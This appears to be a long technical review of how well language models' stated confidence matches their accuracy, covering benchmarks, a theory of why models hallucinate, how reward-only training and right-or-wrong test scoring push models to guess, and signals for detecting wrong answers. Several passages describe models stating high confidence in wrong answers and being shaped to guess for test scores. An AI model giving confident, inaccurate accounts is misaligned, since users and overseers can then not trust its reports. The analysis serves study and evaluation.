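Michael and colleagues measured how much each model lowers its confidence on harder questions, using the slope of overconfidence against difficulty. A slope of 0 means that confidence falls as fast as the chance of being right, and a slope of 1 means that it doesn't fall at all. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996. Its stated confidence averaged about 80% and hardly changed with the margin.

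| LifeEval, group averages | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Slope (0 is best) | 0.17 | 0.73 |
| Correlation of confidence with true probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |

Some reasoning models had probably memorised the life tables. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 check every response, and it found that about 71% of those from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and half of o3's, clearly used specific table values. It found only one such response among Claude Sonnet 3.7's 751, yet that model's ECE was still 0.04, so memorisation doesn't explain the whole advantage.

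A bigger limitation is that LifeEval measures uncertainty about when people die, which a model can work out from general knowledge of mortality. Most confident errors on factual questions involve a model failing to notice that it lacks a fact, and noticing that is a different skill.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, mostly in mathematics and science, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. Scale Labs' leaderboard for the exam gives each model's accuracy and, for most models, a calibration error calculated from stated confidence. This is a root-mean-square (RMS) error, the square root of the Brier score's calibration term, so large gaps between confidence and accuracy count for more than they do in ECE. The figures below were current in May 2026.

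| Model | Accuracy | RMS calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 40.6% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 |
| GLM 4.5 | 8.3% | 79 |
| Nova Pro (Amazon) | 4.4% | 80 |

These errors are very large. A model that was right 46.4% of the time and always stated 97% confidence would have the same calibration error as Gemini 3.1 Pro. This is at least consistent with Dai and Wang's finding that Gemini stated a confidence of 100 on most questions.

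The numbers from *Humanity's Last Exam* would be a misleading guide to everyday use. The organisers accepted a question for review only if several leading models had failed it (or, for multiple choice, had done no better than chance), which favoured questions that models tend to get wrong. Some of the official answers may also be wrong. Wikipedia's entry on the exam cites an investigation by the research organisation FutureHouse, which suggested in 2025 that around 30% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions had wrong official answers. When the official answer is wrong, a correct answer given with 95% confidence counts as a confident error. The organisers now maintain a corrected version, though Scale's leaderboard lists an accuracy of 46.1% but no calibration error for a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5.

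### Wrong answers and abstentions in the newest models

The most useful public test of models released in the past few months is Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which launched in October 2026. It covers factual questions in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1 and an abstention scores 0. The net score is the total per 100 questions.

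Claude Fable 5.2 led Artificial Analysis' AA-Omniscience test in November 2026, with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79% at its highest setting. When the company launched the first version of the test in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one (*AA-Omniscience*, 2025). GPT-5.5 was later the most accurate model, at 57%. The rise to 79% probably understates the progress, because version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy.

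Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + abstained)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model fails to get right. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%. Fable 5.2's accuracy and net score imply that about 12% of its responses were wrong, which makes its hallucination rate roughly 57%.

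The hallucination rate can't show that Fable's answers are much less trustworthy than Gemini's. The table compares Fable with a hypothetical, very cautious model.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Net score | Hallucination rate | Wrong share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 67 | 57% | 13% |
| Invented cautious model | 20% | 3% | 77% | 17 | 4% | 13% |

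A definite answer from either model has the same 13% chance of being wrong. The cautious model gets its low hallucination rate by declining most questions, and a model that declined everything would score 0%. An earlier version of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard listed a tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, as having the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%.

A low hallucination rate shows that a model usually abstains when it can't answer correctly, which is valuable. But the rate doesn't measure calibration, because it is computed from answers and abstentions and ignores the model's stated confidence. A model could abstain at sensible times and still state 99% confidence in every answer it gives.

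The net score also rewards answering even at fairly low confidence, because its 1-point penalty corresponds to a BAS risk threshold of only 50%. With the 9-point penalty that matches a 90% threshold, Fable would score about −29 and the cautious model −7, both worse than a model that never answered.

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that, in its own tests, Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without access to sources. It gave more right answers but also more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower. If that score is right answers minus wrong ones, about half of the extra answers were right. Comparing accuracy alone would have shown only an improvement.

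The system card for Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, uses calibration in a looser sense. It reports that in a biology exercise the model was "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty", overestimating the novelty of minor variations on existing work (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). This is the evaluators' judgement rather than a comparison of stated probabilities with results, but it concerns open-ended research, which has no answer key.

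### Chatbots on public-interest questions

Most chatbot users never see a confidence score. In 2026, Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, ran a test closer to their experience, in which staff put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, they annotated the responses to 22 questions by hand, on subjects that included voter ID and asylum support. They judged factual accuracy, transparency (including whether the chatbot communicated uncertainty), timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

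Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. The recurring errors were presenting outdated information as current and treating rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. In a few cases, a chatbot gave inconsistent answers to the same question.

The test can't produce a calibration figure because it has only 22 questions and no stated probabilities. It does show what confident errors look like in ordinary use. For example, a model gives an out-of-date benefit rule as a plain statement, and Zhou and colleagues found that people rely on plain statements about as much as on emphatic ones.

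### Are more capable models better calibrated, or only more accurate?

More capable models usually have better calibration scores. In *Beyond Confidence* (2026), average confidence exceeded accuracy by 37 points for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, 41 for a small Qwen model, 11 for a GPT model and 10 for a Gemini model, while a Claude model was underconfident by 2.5 points. However, differences in accuracy can produce such gaps even when confidence doesn't change, a problem ACE was designed to address.

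Results from Humanity's Last Exam show little sign that stronger models state less confidence on hard questions than weaker ones do. On Scale's leaderboard, the 22 models with accuracy below 10% average 6% accuracy and a calibration error of 80 points. The 11 models with accuracy above 30% and a published calibration error average 41% accuracy and an error of 45 points. The stronger group's accuracy is 35 points higher and its error 35 points lower, which is what would happen if every model stated about 86% confidence. That figure is rough because the calibration error is a root mean square, which can be larger than the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

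On LifeEval, reasoning models were much better calibrated than chat models of almost the same accuracy, which is the best evidence for a real improvement. The improvement didn't extend to every task. On HaluEval, Claude Sonnet 4's stated confidence averaged 96%, although 48% of the answers were false. The average for its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was 60%. The prompt presented these answers as the models' own, which may have led Sonnet 4 to defend them.

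Accuracy has clearly improved, but calibration has improved on some tasks and not on others. On Scale's leaderboard, Gemini 3.1 Pro has a calibration error of 51, while the model next to it has almost the same accuracy, 46.5%, but a calibration error of 20. This suggests that capability alone doesn't determine calibration, since a model can be much less overconfident on very hard questions without answering them any better.

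## Why do models give wrong answers with high confidence?

Pretraining makes some wrong answers unavoidable, but it tends to leave a model with usable information about which answers are doubtful. Much of the overconfidence seems to come later, from post-training and from tests that give no credit for "I don't know".

### Why pretraining produces errors

The best-known explanation comes from a team at OpenAI and Georgia Tech. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model would produce plausible falsehoods, or hallucinations, even if its training text contained no errors. The team published a revised version in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

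The proof compares generating text with an easier task, classifying statements as valid or not. It divides all the plausible texts a model might produce into a valid set V and a set of errors E. The model's error rate is the total probability it assigns to texts in E.

Now set a test called Is-It-Valid. Half of its examples are valid texts, drawn as often as they occur in the training data, and half are errors picked uniformly at random from E. Any language model can take this test: label a text valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and invalid otherwise. The theorem is

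error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The classifier can go wrong in two ways, and each implies errors in generation.

- It may accept a false text. The test picks any given falsehood with probability 1/(2|E|), but the model generates this one with probability above 1/|E|. The falsehood therefore adds at least twice as much to the error rate as to the misclassification rate.
- It may reject a true text, because the model gives it too little probability. A calibrated model gives low-probability texts about as much total probability as they have in the training data. The true ones can account for at most |V|/|E| of that total, so the rest must fall on falsehoods.

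The term δ measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to texts above the threshold and their total probability in the training data. If δ were large, scaling the model's probabilities for all those texts up or down would lower the training loss, and pretraining should find such a simple improvement.

Suppose, for example, that a model knows nothing about when particular people were born and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. There are 364 false dates for each true one, so each date's probability falls just below the threshold. The classifier therefore rejects every date and gets half the test wrong. The formula then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.73%.

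### Facts that appear once

Kalai and colleagues use an idea from Alan Turing to estimate how many facts a model can't have learned. If 20% of the birthday mentions in a body of text are the only mention of that person's birthday, about 20% of further mentions from the same source would be about people whose birthdays had not appeared. A model trained on that text can memorise the birthdays mentioned once, but it makes errors on the people whose birthdays were missing. The share of one-off mentions is an estimate of how common those people are.

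For facts with no pattern, they prove that with at least 99% probability

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where the singleton rate is the share of the N training examples that state a fact found nowhere else, and |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. The often-quoted conclusion is that a 20% singleton rate means errors on at least 20% of birthdays, but this holds only approximately and for large N. With a million examples and δ = 0, the guaranteed minimum is about 8%. With 100 million it is 18%. They also prove that a calibrated model can get its error rate down to roughly the singleton rate, so the bound is close to the best achievable.

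This explains wrong answers better than it explains confident ones. The model in the birthday example gives each date a probability of 0.3%, so it has little confidence in any of them. In one of the team's own examples, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates when asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, even though it was told to answer only if it knew. Repeating the question would have revealed that the model was guessing, but a user who asked once would have seen a date with no sign of doubt.

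### Assumptions and objections

The proof assumes error-free training text, a finite set of plausible texts, and user questions that resemble those in the training data. The birthday result also assumes that answers are random and independent, with one way to write each. Kalai and colleagues reasonably expect even more errors where most of these assumptions fail. The most important assumption is calibration, because a model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors but is poorly calibrated, with a very large δ.

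They therefore reject the common claim that hallucination is inevitable. A question-answer database attached to a calculator would never hallucinate if it declined everything else. In the *Nature* version they write that well-behaved models "should be poorly calibrated". Calibration here means matching how often kinds of text occur in the training data, so a model that abstains more often than that text does is poorly calibrated in this sense. Its confidence in the answers it does give can still match their accuracy.

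Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, argue that hallucination is inevitable for every model. They list all possible models and inputs, then define a "truth" that differs from the first model's answer on the first input, the second model's answer on the second, and so on, so every model is wrong on at least one input. They also try to prove that each model fails infinitely often, but their proof uses the index k mod (k + 1), which always equals k, so as written it shows only one failure per model. A different index would fix this. They also point to undecidable problems, such as whether an arbitrary program will ever stop.

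These results show that no model can answer everything correctly, but they don't show that every model must state falsehoods. The proof about undecidable problems allows only the answers 0 and 1, so it doesn't apply to a model that can abstain. We can also infer little about questions on birthdays or contract law from a truth constructed to contradict every model.

Missing facts explain only some errors. Books and articles are usually mentioned many times, yet models have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that these errors come from the model itself, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Missing facts also don't explain errors in counting letters. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered that "DEEPSEEK" contains two or three Ds, probably in part because it receives the word as a few tokens instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before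 answering, spelled the word out and counted one D.

Evidence for the singleton result is still limited. Santosh Vempala, one of the four researchers, called the work "entirely theoretical" in the talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. The *Nature* version cites a 2026 study by Miao and Kearns as largely confirming the relationship between one-off facts, calibration and errors.

### Pretrained models are often calibrated

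If pretraining makes models calibrated, they should be less confident in many of their wrong answers. But later training can weaken that calibration. OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 technical report gave an early example, in which the pretrained model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions but much less so after reinforcement learning.

Calibration is easiest to test on multiple-choice questions, because one token is the whole answer. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025), an Apple study presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, extended the test to open questions. The researchers sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one. The share of samples in the largest group is the model's semantic confidence. A model is semantically calibrated if its semantic confidence matches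 how often the largest group is right, so that on questions with 70% semantic confidence, the largest group is right 70% of the time.

Nakkiran and colleagues also base their explanation on the training loss. Suppose a model is right only 60% of the time when its semantic confidence is 70%. Making the answers it favours slightly less likely would lower the loss, so pretraining should remove the gap. But the model can only make this correction if it can tell, before writing the first word, how likely it is to end up at each answer. They prove parts of this argument and leave other steps as conjecture.

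They tested it in more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions.

| Model | Short answer or full sentence | Reasoning step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Well calibrated in nearly all tests | Underconfident in mathematics |
| Instruction-tuned | Often miscalibrated, mostly overconfident | Underconfident on school mathematics, overconfident on harder problems |

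Size made little difference to the base models, and even those below a billion parameters were well calibrated when they answered directly.

Reasoning breaks the calibration because the model doesn't have an answer until it has worked through the problem. The resulting underconfidence is fairly harmless. On school mathematics, the most common answer was almost always right, but many individual attempts went wrong, so agreement between attempts was well below 100%.

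To test the mechanism directly, the researchers also trained small add-ons for Qwen2.5 base models to predict, from the question alone, the spread of answers each model would give. Models whose spread of answers was easier to predict were better calibrated.

These results cover agreement between samples, not stated confidence. They concern the most common of 50 answers, whereas a user normally sees only one answer, and they depend on the questions resembling the training data. The researchers expect worse calibration on TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, where the training text often repeats the wrong answer.

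### How post-training favours guessing

Rewarding correct answers can make a model confident in a doubtful answer. Suppose the model's information gives answer A a 60% chance of being right and answer B a 40% chance. The pretraining loss is lowest when the model produces A 60% of the time and B 40%, so it gives A as often as A is likely to be right. If later training rewards only correct answers, the expected reward is highest when the model always produces A, even though A still has a 60% chance of being right.

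Now pay 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. If the model produces A with frequency q, its expected reward is

0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

which is highest at q = 1. Fully optimised, the model always answers A. It is still right only 60% of the time, but its samples now agree 100% of the time, and the token probability of A is close to 1 as well. On 100 such questions it would make 40 confident errors. Abstaining earns nothing, so it disappears too. Stated confidence doesn't enter the reward, so nothing in this training corrects it.

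Real post-training is more complicated, but the evidence is consistent with this explanation. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B. The version trained further to favour preferred answers over rejected ones was significantly miscalibrated. The base model and a version fine-tuned on example replies, using the same kind of loss as pretraining, were better calibrated. The comparison covers a single family of small models from 2023, so it can't show how large the effect is in current models.

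### Overconfidence from the training algorithm

Changing the reward may not be enough to prevent overconfidence, because the training algorithm can also introduce it. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) found this in Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular algorithm for training reasoning models. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt, then makes responses with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. GRPO also divides each reward's difference from the average by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

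Researchers trained models to predict the probability of random yes-or-no events, using the log of the probability given to the actual outcome as the reward. This is a proper scoring rule, so accurate probabilities should have earned the highest expected reward. But in a simulation with 20 categories of event, the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO pushed the predictions to 1% or 99%, the most extreme values available. The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to predict whether disabling a gene would strongly affect a cell.

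| Training method | ECE, simulation | ECE, gene experiments | AUROC, gene experiments | Accuracy, gene experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 0.69 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 0.72 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.72 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.72 | 67% |

RLOO and PPO are two other standard algorithms. Accuracy barely differed, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed the problem.

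A group of two responses shows why the division does this. Suppose an event happens 80% of the time, and one response predicts 80% while the other predicts 90%. The 90% prediction scores 0.12 higher when the event happens and 0.69 lower when it doesn't, so on average it scores about 0.04 lower (0.2 × 0.69 − 0.8 × 0.12). Dividing by the standard deviation gives the better response +1 and the worse one −1, however large the difference between them. The 90% prediction then gets +1 four times out of five, for an average of +0.6. Larger groups keep some information about the size of the difference, but Bereket and Leskovec show that the same bias remains and grows as the predictions become more extreme.

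This is strong evidence that GRPO has a flaw and that the flaw is easy to fix. It doesn't show how much GRPO contributes to confident errors in chatbots, which are usually trained with rewards for correct answers rather than accurate probabilities.

### Why right-or-wrong marking rewards guessing

Developers choose between models partly by their test scores. If a test gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or an abstention, an answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p. Any guess with p above 0, even a random guess at someone's birthday, therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining.

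Kalai and colleagues show the effect with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA. The last two rows show the same answers rescored with penalties of 1 and 3 points per wrong answer.

| Per 100 questions | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 20.6 | 16.0 |
| Wrong | 76.8 | 20.8 |
| Not answered | 2.6 | 63.2 |
| Score, penalty of 1 | −56.2 | −4.8 |
| Score, penalty of 3 | −209.8 | −46.4 |

o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini, although it gives almost four times as many wrong answers. When the researchers told both models to guess, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, above o4-mini's 20.2%. GPT-5-mini had scored lower before because it abstained. Abstaining was mostly sensible, since comparing GPT-5-mini's two runs suggests that fewer than one in ten of its extra guesses were right.

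They also surveyed ten benchmarks from four influential leaderboards in mid-2025. Nine mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know": GPQA, MMLU-Pro, IFEval, Omni-MATH, BBH, the hardest problems in MATH, MuSR, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. In the tenth, WildBench, another model rates replies from 1 to 10. The rating instructions suggest 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair reply with factual errors, so WildBench may also favour guessing.

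The survey establishes how the tests are scored, but it can't show how much overconfidence the scoring causes, because developers also use private tests, and newer public ones such as AA-Omniscience subtract points for wrong answers.

### A penalty that makes abstaining worthwhile

The proposed remedy is to mark tests with the same payoffs as BAS, at a chosen threshold t: 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong one. The expected score for answering is then

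p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p − t. Answering therefore beats abstaining exactly when p is greater than t.

With t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right is worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, and one with a 70% chance is worth 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2. (The 2025 preprint gives the penalty as 2, which is a mistake. That would put the threshold at two thirds.)

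Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea in human exams. Kalai and colleagues also propose that the question itself state the penalty, and that established benchmarks adopt this practice. A model can then guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. Developers who don't want to choose a single threshold t for training can average the reward over many thresholds.

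The *Nature* version tests this on SimpleQA with four leading models of 2025, with and without a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. With no penalty stated, the safeguard reduced accuracy by 3 to 13 points, so a developer judged on accuracy would reject it. The table gives average scores per question with a penalty of 1.

| Model | Penalty not stated | Penalty stated | Penalty stated, with safeguard |
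|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the penalty helped every model, and the safeguard helped further. The safeguard also reportedly improves accuracy when the prompt states that wrong answers carry no penalty, but that condition used a different procedure, which picks the better of two answers instead of abstaining. That result is therefore little evidence of whether accuracy tests would still discourage abstention.

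At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models without the safeguard scored below zero, even though the prompt included the scoring rule. They would have scored higher by never answering.

### What prompting alone fails to change

*I-CALM* (Zong, Li et al., 2026) tests a fuller version of the same idea. Its prompt includes a request for a confidence score, payoffs of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for abstaining, and five principles such as "Do not make assumptions without evidence." With these payoffs, answering has a higher expected payoff than abstaining only above 70% confidence.

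The test had two stages, to check that the models were not abstaining indiscriminately. The model first answered or abstained. If it abstained, it then had to give its best guess, which showed whether the withheld answer would have been wrong. The table gives rounded figures calculated from the results on PopQA, a set of factual questions that includes many obscure ones.

| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
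|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, plain prompt | 45 | 52 | 3 |
| GPT-5 mini, I-CALM | 36 | 20 | 44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, plain prompt | 56 | 44 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, I-CALM | 48 | 23 | 29 |
| Llama 3 8B, plain prompt | 31 | 66 | 4 |
| Llama 3 8B, I-CALM | 22 | 23 | 55 |

With I-CALM, GPT-5 mini gave 32 fewer wrong answers and 9 fewer right ones, which is a large reduction in wrong answers for a change of prompt. But a simpler method gives most of the benefit by asking the model for its confidence and withholding the least confident answers. When both methods answered the same share of questions, the simpler one did slightly better than I-CALM on GPT-5 mini and slightly worse on Gemini. Zong and colleagues report that I-CALM targets abstentions 28.7% better on average, but that average combines an 8% fall for GPT-5 mini with gains of 16% for Gemini and 78% for Llama, a small model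 from 2024.

The models also don't follow the payoffs very closely. If they answered only when they had more than a 70% chance of being right, over 70% of their answers would be right. The actual figures were 64%, 68% and 49%. In a separate test on GPT-5 mini without the five principles, raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100 left the share of wrong answers at about 42%, although answering was worthwhile only above 99.4% confidence. Raising the reward for abstaining to 40 cut the share to about 29%. The model still kept answering, although abstaining every time would have earned far more.

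Prompting didn't give the models more knowledge either. GPT-5 mini was wrong on about 55% of questions with I-CALM and 54% with the plain prompt, counting the best guesses it had withheld. Stated confidence also remained far too high in two of the three models. On the questions they chose to answer, the ECE was 0.31 for Gemini and 0.50 for Llama. Llama would get that score if it stated about 98% confidence and was right half the time. Researchers have begun to look for the circuits inside models that produce this overconfidence.

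The wrong answers that I-CALM removed for GPT-5 mini were mainly those with low or medium stated confidence. I-CALM is therefore useful for filtering out doubtful answers but much less useful for confident errors, because the payoffs have little effect when the model reports no doubt.

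## Which signals best separate a model's right answers from its wrong ones?

For a reasoning model that users can only prompt, asking twice and combining the stated confidence with whether the two answers agree gives the best separation for the compute used. This method misses wrong answers that the model repeats with high confidence. Comparing the model's answers with those of other models catches some of these. A probe can also catch some, if the developer has the model's weights and a set of answers labeled right or wrong. Mistakes that many models share are the hardest to detect.

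| Signal | What it requires | Extra cost per question | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Access to the probabilities | None | Wrong answers with high probability |
| Stated confidence | A prompt | A few tokens | Wrong answers given with the model's usual high number |
| Agreement between samples | Repeated prompts | One full answer per sample | The same wrong answer every time |
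| Disagreement between models | Other models | From one reading of the answer to several new answers | Wrong answers that the models share |
| Probe | Weights and marked answers | Almost none after training | Errors unlike those in its training data |

### Signals from a single answer

Token probabilities require no extra model calls because the model computes them as it generates the answer. As a confidence signal, researchers use either the probability of the whole answer, usually corrected for length, or the entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. A variant called P(True) needs a short second call, in which researchers show the model its own answer and record the probability it assigns to the verdict "True".

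*Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) compared ten methods of estimating confidence across 11 models, including GPT-4o and several sizes of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The table shows results for six of the methods, averaged over the models, on science questions (SciQ) and on PopQA.

| Signal | AUROC, SciQ | ECE, SciQ | AUROC, PopQA | ECE, PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.84 | 0.39 |
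| P(True) | 0.73 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Stated confidence | 0.64 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Probe on the finished answer | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.88 | 0.14 |
| Probe on the question only | 0.68 | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.08 |
| Attention score | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.61 | 0.05 |

The attention score, a statistic of the model's internal attention patterns, has the lowest ECE on both tests but ranks right answers above wrong ones only slightly better than chance. On PopQA, answer probability ranks answers well, but its values are far too high or too low. Stated confidence is poorly calibrated on PopQA and also ranks answers poorly.

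Token probabilities are less useful on some other tests. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) found that entropy averaged an AUROC of only 0.59 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) reports that the signal reverses on requests for citations. It also notes that a trained refusal such as "I don't know" has the same low entropy as a confident right answer, so entropy may become less informative as models learn to abstain.

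Stated confidence depends heavily on how the prompt asks for it. Ghosh and colleagues tested small Qwen2.5 models with three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and a choice between answering and passing. In the choice format, a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 2. The rank correlation was 0.13 between number and label, 0.25 between label and choice, and −0.07 between number and choice. The models gave a number of 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 responses, but passed on 27% of those questions. With these payoffs, passing is the better choice only when the chance of being right is below two thirds.

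Verbal expressions of confidence are no more reliable than numerical ones. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) estimates that "almost certain" corresponds to about 68% confidence when GPT-4o uses it, compared with 92% when people do. For "very likely", the figures are 36% and 85%. The paper's method learns what confidence such phrases correspond to, but it still had an AUROC of only 0.60 to 0.72 when applied across models.

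### Agreement between samples and semantic entropy

If a model is guessing, it will often give a different answer when asked again. Counting identical strings would overstate the variation, because a model can word the same answer in many ways. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, solved this by measuring variation in meaning:

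1. Sample ten answers to the question.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a second language model or a smaller classifier judges.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups, H = −Σ p(k) ln p(k), where p(k) is the share of answers in group k.

One of their examples asks for the target of the drug sotorasib, which is a protein variant called KRAS G12C. Suppose six of ten answers say G12C, three say G12D and one names something else. Then

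H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.90

H would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and ln 10, or 2.30, if all ten differed. *HalluScan* (2026) divides H by this maximum to get a score between 0 and 1, which here is 0.39. Neither H nor this score is a probability of being right, so semantic entropy must be converted into one before its calibration can be measured. The share of answers in the largest group, 60% here, can be used directly as a confidence.

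Across 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy, which ignores meaning, and 0.698 for P(True). The tests used 2023 models such as Llama 2, and the margin may differ for newer ones.

The method depends on how strictly answers are grouped and on the sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are. In one of the paper's own examples, overly strict grouping separated "1998" from "1 October 1998" and wrongly flagged the answer as doubtful. Too much randomness inflates the entropy and too little hides real inconsistency, according to *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026). Post-training can also remove the variation the method relies on. According to *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), instruction-tuned models may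 give nearly the same answer each time even when they are uncertain.

Farquhar and colleagues say they target only arbitrary errors, where the answer changes from one attempt to the next. If a model gives the wrong answer G12D ten times out of ten, its semantic entropy is 0, the same as if it had given the right answer ten times. This is a serious weakness on questions about popular misconceptions. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), semantic entropy from five samples had an AUROC of only 0.58 on TruthfulQA. Wrong answers had higher entropy on average (0.115 against 0.060), but both values are close to zero.

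### How many samples are worth paying for?

A reasoning model generates a long chain of reasoning for each sample, so drawing ten samples takes a lot of compute. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, measured how much each extra sample improves uncertainty estimates. They tested three open reasoning models with 8 to 30 billion parameters on 17 tasks, allowing up to 60,000 tokens per sample.

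The table shows the AUROC of three signals: the share of samples that gave the most common answer, the average confidence stated in those samples, and the unweighted average of these two numbers.

| Signal and number of samples | Mathematics | Other sciences | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence, 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement, 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
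| Agreement, 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Combined, 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Combined, 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

The combined score with two samples separates right answers from wrong ones better than either signal alone with eight. Going from two samples to eight takes four times the compute and adds about 4 points of AUROC in mathematics and 2 elsewhere. Two is therefore a sensible default, and more samples are worth considering mainly for mathematics or for questions where an error would have serious consequences.

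Combining sample agreement with stated confidence works because the two signals carry different information when there are few samples. With two samples, agreement alone sorts questions into just two groups, and stated confidence ranks the answers within each group. As the number of samples grows, the signals become more correlated and combining them helps less. Part of the benefit is also arithmetic. When two answers differ, at most one is right, and the method picks between them at random, so its answer is wrong at least half the time.

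The exact weighting hardly matters. More elaborate prompts don't help much either. Having the model reread its whole reasoning and rate it gave roughly the same AUROC as just asking for a number, and it required another pass.

The combined score reached only 0.654 in law with two samples and 0.681 with eight. Del and colleagues did not measure calibration, so a combined score of 0.9 doesn't mean a 90% chance of being right. A wrong answer that the model gives twice with 99% confidence still gets nearly the highest possible score.

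### Disagreement between different models

A second model may not make the same mistake. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, a study led from MIT, use this to find answers that one model repeats consistently but wrongly. They compute three quantities from the similarity in meaning between answers:

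- own variation = 1 − average similarity among the model's own answers
- total uncertainty = 1 − average similarity between the model's answers and other models' answers
- model gap = total uncertainty − own variation

Suppose model A always answers Sydney when asked for the capital of Australia, while three of four other models answer Canberra and one answers Sydney. For simplicity, let similarity be 1 for the same city and 0 for different ones. Model A's own variation is 0, so sampling it again does not reveal the error. Its average similarity to the others is 0.25, so the model gap and the total uncertainty are both 0.75.

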